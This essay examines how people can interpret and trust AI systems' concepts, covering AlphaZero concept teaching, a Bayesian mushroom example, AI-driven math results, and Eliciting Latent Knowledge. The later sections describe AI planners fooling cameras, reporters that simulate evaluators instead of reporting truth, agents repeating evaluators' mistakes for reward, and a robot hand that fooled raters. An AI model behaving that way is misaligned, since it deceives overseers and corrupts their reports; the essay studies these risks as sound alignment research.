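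Davidson took a harder line in "The Myth of the Subjective", where he called the idea of a conceptual scheme "forever beyond our grasp" meaningless. He said this was because of what we mean by a system of concepts, not because of any human limitation. He held that states of mind just are the states whose contents we can discover in well-known ways. On this view, if a network forecast storms using states that nobody could ever interpret, those states wouldn't be beliefs or involve concepts. That may be a reasonable way to use the words, but the forecasts would be just as good, and people who relied on them would still want to know what the states tracked.

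### Concepts not yet learned

A person who has never seen snow may be unable to think that snow is falling, but can acquire the thought in an afternoon. Edward uses this example to distinguish what someone can't conceive of now from what they could never conceive of without a dramatic improvement in their mental faculties. Nagel's argument concerns the second kind. McGinn (1993) thinks we have already run into a case of it, because the human intellect can't solve the problem of how mind and body are related, although the problem is nothing special in itself.

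The people who met M had to learn a concept of the first kind. They couldn't translate M into the words they already had, but they could learn to use it as the system did by pushing things around, much as children learn their first words. Their own language then had a word for mass. Davidson needs to count this as translation into "our language". Otherwise, a language with a word for mass would have been partly untranslatable until people learned the concept. But if "our language" includes every language we could come to speak, his thesis depends on what we can learn, and philosophers can't settle that by reflecting on truth.

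Interpreters can't easily tell whether a concept they lack is one they could learn, since a failure to learn something so far is weak evidence that nobody could. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may lie near the human limit, because people have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it in a century. Physicists nevertheless teach the theory and make predictions with it. If another species used quantum mechanics, physicists could interpret what it said about electrons, even without an intuitive picture.

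### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts that people could learn, because programs have been stronger than any human for decades. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans don't have.

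The researchers represented a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the network's internal space. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They looked for a vector that scores the network's internal states higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones, so that it measures something AlphaZero was aiming for. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. They also concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since choosing well there was likely to require knowledge the program had acquired late in training.

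Most of the resulting vectors were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to an earlier version of itself, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, and removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

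Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to learn thirteen of the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, first attempting four puzzles per concept. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

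| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains, two losses and a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error implies.

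The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the four may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further on, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which would have lost the game if Black's pawn had not moved. Every move can be written in ordinary chess notation, but the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied them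 went from solving none out of four to solving two out of four, though no one could put the concept into words.

So experts can apparently learn at least some machine concepts from examples, without a translation. The study can't show how many concepts experts are unable to learn, because it kept only those that another version of AlphaZero could learn from a small set of positions.

### Will capable AI share our concepts?

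AI researchers disagree about how closely the concepts of advanced systems will resemble ours. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads very different learners to much the same concepts. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, thinks the hypothesis is probably right. He believes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, basically rejects it, and he traces most of their disagreement to this. He gives Yudkowsky's side a probability of 10–20%. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have reasonably short translations into a strong AI's ontology. If it fails badly, a faithful translation of a concept like "human" might be too long to fit in the system, and no instruction that used the word would be safe.

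A reply in the comments, apparently by Yudkowsky, is less sweeping than that summary. The writer expects the AI's concepts to resemble ours where they help predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find it thinking about electrons. The writer expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". The writer also thinks human values are heavily reflective.

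Another commenter points out that an AI that predicts people has to keep track of what people value. A tutoring program, for example, will teach badly if it can't tell which explanations students will find easy, however it works internally. So a capable system would probably have our reflective concepts available when it thinks about us, but it could still use quite different ones to make its own plans.

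*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts for perceptible things will stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are likely to become alien. Ours would already be alien to the ancient Greeks, whose concept of a dog was much the same as ours. This seems to conflict with the remark about electrons, but both could be right, because electrons belong to the physics that people already have and the essay is mainly about physics that they don't.

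Results from chess partly support both sides. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero, which favours Wentworth. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the network may just use the human concepts early on and then keep only what it has worked out from them. Chess is also a poor test of the reply to Wentworth, because control of the centre depends on the board and not on how the player's mind works.

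### Ants and anteaters

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether human concepts have counterparts in the machine. Conitzer, in a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, worries instead that our concepts may be too narrow, even if a superintelligent system understands all of them and wants to do what we ask. The system will have options that we could never have imagined, and we may lack the concepts to say which of them we want.

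Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and writes their memoirs. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying they don't know what to do. In another, the humans can act as they like and love killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants would hate this if they could understand what an anteater farm is, but they can't. In a third, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

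We may not be so badly off, since people, unlike ants, can wonder whether they are missing something. People also have language and culture, and perhaps with help from AI they could keep learning long enough to have a say in most decisions. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence stops a little above the human level. But it would require that nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. The grandmasters' results are mildly encouraging, though they come from the world's best players working on a game whose rules they already knew.

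In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The Council's members disagree about how to interpret the ants' limited communication and behaviour. No ant has ever had an opinion about space travel, and an ant that could form one would be a very different creature. Conitzer suggests that the Council might give up on such questions and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, in which case it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

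## How can an interpreter find out that it is the one mistaken?

Conitzer's Council has to guess at opinions that no ant has ever held. An interpreter has more evidence when she and the system share a concept and disagree about what it applies to. The mushroom interpreter, for example, thinks that ten white-gilled kinds are safe to eat, and the system applies its label T to all ten. If she maximizes agreement, she keeps her opinion fixed and adjusts the meaning she assigns to T. But if she treats her opinion as uncertain, the same observation is evidence about both what T means and whether the mushrooms are poisonous.

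### Working out meaning and fact together

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the interpreter looks at the verdicts on the ten kinds, she gives a probability of 0.98 to the meaning "poisonous", because it fits how the system uses T elsewhere, and 0.02 to "poisonous or white-gilled". Her opinion of all ten comes from one rule about white gills, so the example assumes that they are either all poisonous or all safe. She thinks there is a 5% chance that they are poisonous. If T means "poisonous" and the ten kinds are safe, the system has a 1% chance of wrongly applying T to all of them. In every other case, it is certain to apply T to all ten.

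The system does apply T to all ten. By Bayes' theorem, the interpreter should multiply the probability of each of the four possibilities by the chance that it would lead to this observation, then divide each result by their total, 0.0783.

| Meaning of T | The ten kinds | Probability before | Chance that the system applies T to all ten | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 0.049 | 1 | 0.63 |
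| Poisonous | Safe | 0.931 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Poisonous or white-gilled | Poisonous | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Poisonous or white-gilled | Safe | 0.019 | 1 | 0.24 |

The probability that the ten kinds are poisonous rises from 5% to about 64%. The interpreter also becomes less sure of her translation, since the probability of the longer meaning rises from 2% to about 25%.

An interpreter who was certain that the ten kinds are safe could use only the second and fourth rows. She would compare 0.98 × 0.01 with 0.02 × 1 and be about 67% confident in the wrong translation. The first interpreter would reach the same figure if a laboratory reported that the mushrooms were safe, so the certain interpreter is treating her own opinion as if it were a laboratory result.

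The answer depends heavily on how reliable the system is. If its chance of making this mistake is 20% instead of 1%, the probability that the mushrooms are poisonous rises only to about 20%. That is still four times what it was, and high enough to justify leaving them out of the soup. The interpreter will think the mushrooms are more likely than not to be poisonous only if the chance of the mistake is below about 3.3%. Even if the system could never make this mistake, she would put the probability that they are poisonous at only 72%, because she isn't sure what T means.

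She can test what T means on the painted mushroom, which is not one of the ten kinds and contains no poison. If the system doesn't apply T to it, she can rule out the longer meaning, and the probability that the ten kinds are poisonous rises from 64% to 84%. The interpreter who was certain that the ten kinds are safe would learn from the same test that T means "poisonous", and would conclude that the system had made a mistake.

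The ten verdicts shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence, because one mistake could produce them all. A system that generalised too far from some poisonous relatives would get all ten wrong together. The 1% is the chance of one such mistake, just as the 5% is the chance that the interpreter's one rule is false. If the system instead mislabelled one safe kind in ten, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten wrong only once in ten billion times.

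### Where the 1% comes from

The interpreter can't estimate the system's reliability by checking its answers against her own opinions, because then every disagreement would count as the system's error. She needs cases where something other than her opinion about mushrooms determines the correct answer.

Shared observations are the easiest to find. If the system correctly reports how many mushrooms are in a basket and which have broken stems, the interpreter knows that its sensors work and that she understands some of its words. But this gives her little evidence about whether it can recognise poison. She learns more if the system predicts that a guest who has eaten a certain mushroom will be ill by evening, because she can recognise an ill guest whatever she thinks about the mushroom. Predictions that she would have rejected are especially useful, because if they both expected the guest to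 be ill, the illness is no evidence that the system knows more than she does.

She can also keep a record of the system's answers to questions that people later settle. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes all failure rates are equally likely at the start, puts the chance of failure after *n* successes and no failures at 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, she needs 29 successes to bring the chance below 3.3%, and 98 to bring it down to 1%. A group of related kinds that the system could have got wrong together counts as only one success, so a hundred verdicts on mushrooms might amount to only ten.

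A high overall success rate doesn't settle who is right when the two disagree. If the system is right on a share *s* of yes/no questions and the interpreter on a share *h*, and their errors are independent, the system is right in this share of their disagreements:

*s*(1 − *h*) / [*s*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *s*)].

A system that is right 99% of the time will be right in 96% of its disagreements with an interpreter who is right 80% of the time, but in only 9% of its disagreements with one who is right 99.9% of the time. An interpreter should therefore check who was right in past disagreements, preferably on the same subject. After the painted mushroom case, she expects the system to be right in about five of every six similar disputes. If the system was wrong in most of the disputes that a laboratory settled, her estimates were wrong.

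### Does understanding a speaker give a reason to believe it?

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning anything people tell one another, disagree about whether a hearer needs a record like this before trusting a speaker. David Hume thought so. He held that we trust what people say because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues that nobody could gather that experience from scratch. Coady imagines Martians whose reports never match the facts, and argues that visitors could not work out what the reports meant or have any reason to call them reports. If that is right, anyone who understands what a community says already has some reason to think its reports are generally reliable. Davidson made much the same argument about beliefs.

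The argument helps the mushroom interpreter, but much less than she needs. A system that applied T to the right mushrooms only 70% of the time could still mean "poisonous" by it, and she could work this out if its errors were scattered. So she could understand a system that isn't reliable enough to correct her. Coady's argument also allows for speakers who are honest about most things but lie about one.

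In "Content Preservation" (1993), Tyler Burge argued that we are entitled to accept what someone presents to us as true, even without a record of their past reliability, provided that we understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. His reason is that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth.

Under this principle, the interpreter may believe the system about a mushroom she has never seen. But her own opinion of the white-gilled kinds already gives her a reason to reject its verdict on them, so she still has to decide which reason is stronger. It is also doubtful that the principle covers T. Because T is an internal label, it doesn't present anything to anyone as true, so it can't be a lie, but nobody has vouched for it either.

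In practice, an interpreter learns what a system means and how reliable it is from much the same evidence. The interpreter here thinks that T means "poisonous" partly because the system's verdicts match her own opinions on the other ninety kinds. The same ninety verdicts show that the system can recognise poison. But she was already right about all ninety kinds, so the verdicts don't show how well the system does where she is wrong.

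### Two corrections from autumn 2026

In two recent cases in mathematics, AI systems corrected human experts. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Checking every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026) reports that the exponent in the new method grows no faster than a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*. Running programs could not have established this, because the hypothesis is about how the number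 of steps grows as *n* increases without limit.

The second case is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power ω for which a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^ω operations. The schoolbook method gives 3. Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound to 2.81 in 1969, and later work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent can't be below 2, since the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's models proved in October 2026 that it is at most 9/4, and in November that it is no lower.

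People had little basis for their expectations. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about an exponent of 2 came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. Aaronson doubted them but had no strong argument for a higher number. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why people believed two related conjectures that AI has also refuted. The reasons in the notes were that many people had looked for faster methods without success and that Gasarch thought the conjectures were true.

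Researchers also tend to guess that a neat number is the final answer. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, give the example of a 1976 method for planning a round trip, which guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought nobody could improve on 1.5, but in 2020 three researchers did, by 1 part in 10³⁶.

So the experts had good reason to treat these beliefs as uncertain, and some did. Ten years before the refutation, Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) listed a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among assumptions that nobody could be completely confident about, though it said nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

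### Why mathematicians changed their minds

Mathematicians could have explained the new results in the same three ways as the mushroom verdicts. The models might have made a mistake or meant something different by "exponent", or the humans might have been wrong.

A change of meaning was easy to rule out because humans had asked the questions and had already defined the words in them. The proof that the exponent can't be below 9/4 uses unfamiliar methods, and Maier describes a long detour through "sphere tensors" and networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. But a reader can know what the proof's last line means without understanding any of this.

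To rule out a mistake, mathematicians could use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a proof passes Lean's check, a person has to interpret only the theorem and the definitions it uses. For the exponent, Maier found these in a short, readable file, which defines an operation, counts each one as one unit, and states that the exponent is 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the whole Lean proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

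Some interpretation remains. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or models stating a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what they intended. The file on the exponent departs slightly from OpenAI's paper in the same way, because the paper allows division and the file doesn't. The difference matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems one can remove the divisions without changing the exponent.

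*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a translation into Lean can hide a mistake. In one example, a user gives a chatbot a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The user asks for the same argument in Lean, and the chatbot writes a correct proof with the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which Lean accepts. This is much like charity, since the translation replaces the user's mistake with a correct argument and so removes the evidence of the error.

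Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They accept that a Lean check shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that the check doesn't support the argument in the accompanying paper. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but it matters to anyone hoping to learn the reasoning.

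*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that one of Anthropic's models independently found a similar method on 16 October, with no human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then wrote simpler proofs. Several researchers re-proved the October result on matrix multiplication, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for human readers. Independent confirmation is strong evidence. In the mushroom example, agreement from a second system with its own 1% chance of making the same mistake would raise the probability of poison from 84% to 99.8%.

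Many people who accepted the results had not checked them. Fortnow hadn't verified the AI refutation when he called it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". He has trusted human proofs in the same way. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he says he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, but gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs and trusted their authors and other readers.

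Mathematicians changed their minds about the exponent because they had only guessed that it was 2, not simply out of deference to the machines. If a model had produced a Lean proof that there are only finitely many primes, they would have looked first for a mistake in the definitions, because they have a proof of the opposite. The physicians who bled their patients would have been harder to correct, since they thought they knew that bloodletting worked.

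### Questions that nobody can check

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, an advantage few other subjects share. Even in mathematics, a system's record on answers that people have checked may not hold for answers they haven't. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Open No More*, count 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's first October release, only some of which OpenAI had formalised in Lean. Later that month, according to Maier, the company withdrew three unformalised manuscripts because of a sign error. Maier concludes that the formalised results deserve more weight than the rest. Their good record is partly due to Lean, which rejects faulty proofs before publication, so it is weaker evidence of how well the model does without Lean.

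The same release contained solutions to fewer than 10% of the problems that OpenAI had given its system. A failed proof usually has a gap that a careful reader or a proof checker can find. If the problems had been questions whose answers nobody could test, the system might have answered the rest just as confidently.

Suppose the mushroom system has a long record of success with poisons that act within a day. It now applies T to a kind of mushroom that people have eaten for generations, and its explanation is that the mushroom causes a fatal disease thirty years later. No laboratory has a test for this. To use invented numbers again, the interpreter thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is reliable about all poisons and a 30% chance that it is reliable only about fast ones. In either case she expects the same success with fast poisons, so a thousand more successes would leave these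 probabilities unchanged. They would also leave the meaning of T uncertain, because every one of them would fit a label that means "harmful within a day".

She can narrow the gap by testing the system on poisons that take a week to act, then a month, then a year. If it is right about 99% of the first group, 95% of the second and 80% of the third, she has a good reason not to trust it about poisons that take thirty years. If its accuracy stays high, she has some reason to trust it, especially if engineers can show that it uses the same chemistry throughout. She could also test it on slow poisons whose effects doctors have recorded, if the system hasn't read the records.

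She would still have no direct way to check this mushroom. She can stop serving it in the meantime and lose very little. The decision would be harder if the system said that the mushroom prevented a fatal disease thirty years later, because then she would be taking a risk whether she served it or not.

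## Can a model be trained to report what it knows when humans supply the answers?

The mushroom interpreter can't check whether a mushroom causes a fatal disease thirty years later. If the system has worked this out, she might train it to answer questions in English by rewarding correct answers to questions she can check, and hope that it stays honest when she asks about slow poisons. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined whether developers can rely on this kind of training. The latent knowledge in the title consists of facts that a model represents but its users can't see. For every training method they had thought of, they could describe a case in which it would produce a model that gives false answers even though it knows the true ones.

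### The diamond and the camera

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People say which forecast videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos like those.

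The search may find a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The video will look fine, but the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere in its calculations to forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. Developers could install more cameras, but a better planner might fool those too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore suppose that the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developers don't know the answers in the cases they care about most, so they train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people understand everything that happens.

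At least two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that. Their answers are the same in the easy cases, but when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

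### Two networks and a map

Christiano and colleagues compare the two reporters more exactly by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In both networks, some variables stand for the actions and the video, and the rest stand for whatever connects them.

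The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator maps the predictor's variables to the human's by searching the points for the diamond and selecting the human's value that covers that point. The human simulator carries over only the actions and the video, then infers the diamond's location as a person would.

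The two networks describe the world using different kinds of things, which is an ontology mismatch, but the map between them is short here. In other cases it is less simple. Suppose the predictor represents only physical fields that change from moment to moment, so nothing in its network stays the same for a minute, and someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. The reporter should still say yes if nobody has touched the chair, because people use "the same chair" to explain why it looks as it did before. It should say no if someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy.

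In another example, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and the predictor represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is people's only explanation for such outbreaks, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, or that there was none if someone had poisoned the guests. This is close to charity, because it interprets "miasma" so that people's usual judgements about outbreaks are true. It also leaves people with a false theory of disease, which Christiano and colleagues accept because they want honest answers to questions that people can already ask, and don't require the reporter to teach new concepts. They also consider miasma too vague a concept to test honesty clearly.

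In the worst case, the predictor's network has no variables that resemble familiar objects, and the answer to a simple question depends on a large part of the network. Christiano and colleagues still assume a correct map exists. But nobody knows how to write it down, and it may be much longer than a description of how people reason.

### Preferring the simpler reporter

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible case in which that training would produce a human simulator. One proposal is to penalize complexity, so that training selects the simpler of two reporters that answer the training questions equally well. This might favour the direct translator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human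 reasoning.

The breaker replies that the definitions may be very long. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. The predictor represents every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the counts by supposing that objects of various sizes move in characteristic ways. The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up an object to tell whether the object is present. For an object that fills a 200-by-200 square, a plain list of the pattern has 40,000 entries. The human simulator needs only the object's size and the way it moves, which take a few lines to describe. If the objects are large enough, their definitions are longer than the model of human reasoning, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

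Simplicity favoured the correct meaning of T because that meaning took a single word, but it doesn't help the builder when the correct translation is long.

The counterexample shows that the penalty can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent case that defeats it, because they want one that will still work for systems far more capable than people. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, most human concepts will have short translations, and the penalty might work well in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case.

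### The same answer key

Training a reporter on human answers favours the reporter that matches the most answers, just as charity applied by counting agreements favours the translation that matches the most human verdicts. On yes/no questions, a reporter's error rate is one minus its agreement score.

Suppose the mushroom interpreter trains a reporter to answer "Is this kind poisonous?" from the system's internal states. She supplies the training answers herself, including her ten wrong answers about the white-gilled kinds.

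| Reporter | Matches her answers on the other ninety kinds | Matches her answers on all 100 | Its answer about the white-gilled kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 90 | 90 | Poisonous |
| Human simulator | 90 | 100 | Safe |

If she includes the white-gilled kinds in training, the direct translator loses ten points for answering correctly. If she leaves them out, the two reporters tie.

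The human simulator gives the same answers she would get by mistranslating T. If she takes T to mean "poisonous or white-gilled", she will count a kind as poisonous, in the system's view, only when the system applies T to it and its gills are dark. The answers she gets this way match her own opinion on all 100 kinds. So under both methods, a reading that tells her nothing new can get a perfect score.

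Training also differs from charity because it creates a new reporter, which the human answers help to shape. Charity interprets an existing system, in which T means "poisonous" whatever the interpreter decides. If the new reporter becomes a human simulator, it works out the interpreter's opinion, so she can't fix the problem by translating its words more carefully. She would have to train a different reporter.

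A translation also has to give each word a meaning that fits every sentence containing it. A reporter can be any calculation the network can perform, including a model of the person who marks its answers, so training a reporter can go wrong in more ways than translation can.

The consequences may also be worse than those of a mistranslation, which gives the interpreter false beliefs about the system but doesn't change how the system behaves. The vault's planner searches for plans that get good reports, and if the reporter is a human simulator, plans that fool people get good reports.

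### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest model. They represent the world as a network of variables, with extra nodes for the model's decisions and the score it receives.

The running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. A variable is latent for anyone who can't observe it directly when making a decision. Sunshine is latent for the developers because the reports don't include it, though they can guess it from the temperature and rainfall. An agent is a rule that specifies how to behave under every possible change in circumstances. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a good agent stops relying on it. An agent is robustly capable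 if its behaviour earns the highest expected score after every such change.

An honest answer reports the agent's own best guess. If the agent observes *o*, the answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if and only if, for every possible value *y*′,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*),

where Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities. If it gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, "sunny" is the honest answer even on a foggy day. Finally, a training strategy consists of a scoring rule that uses only what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm.

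Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer is honest exactly when it tells the truth. Even so, two further results show why developers may not get honest agents by rewarding true answers.

The first is about evaluators who make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns the highest score. The mushroom interpreter's mistakes are predictable if she includes the white-gilled kinds, since all ten come from one rule. Random mistakes would do less harm, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth.

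The second result is the impossibility theorem. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

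The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is best for both goals. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the best behaviour for one goal then fails completely by the standard of the other. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator has a perfect training record, so a strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect records may produce it.

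Flawless feedback can't distinguish an honest, well-informed agent from one that simulates the evaluator, because both give the same answers when the evaluator is right. They differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, and on those the evaluator's answer rewards the simulator. The reporters in the table would still tie if the interpreter added a million more mushrooms that she classifies correctly.

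Better evaluators help but do not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the answers. Training would then penalize a reporter that simulates the watchers. But it would not penalize one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, and that reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands.

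The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, and it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. Real learning algorithms favor some solutions over others, including simple ones, among other things. If developers knew that their algorithm favored honest reporters, the theorem would not apply to it, even if the scoring rule depended only on answers.

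The agents in the theorem are also defined entirely by how they behave, so the theorem doesn't rule out training that depends on how a model reaches its answers. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, had already said it suspected that better data would not be enough and that developers would need to "open up the black box". It wrote this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of a contest for new ideas.

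Using the predictor's internal state in training doesn't guarantee honest reports either. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest attracted 197 proposals, and the organisers had a counterexample to each main type. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same, because a human simulator's answers would not change. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would find believable.

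Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. They set aside ontology mismatch and say that it may be hard even to define honesty about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. This assumption limits what the theorem covers, but it also makes the result more worrying, because the human simulator is a danger even when translation is easy.

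### Keeping track of what the evaluator believes

If human answers contain mistakes, developers could try to record them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who know what the evaluators believed can count that approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for holding a hand in front of it.

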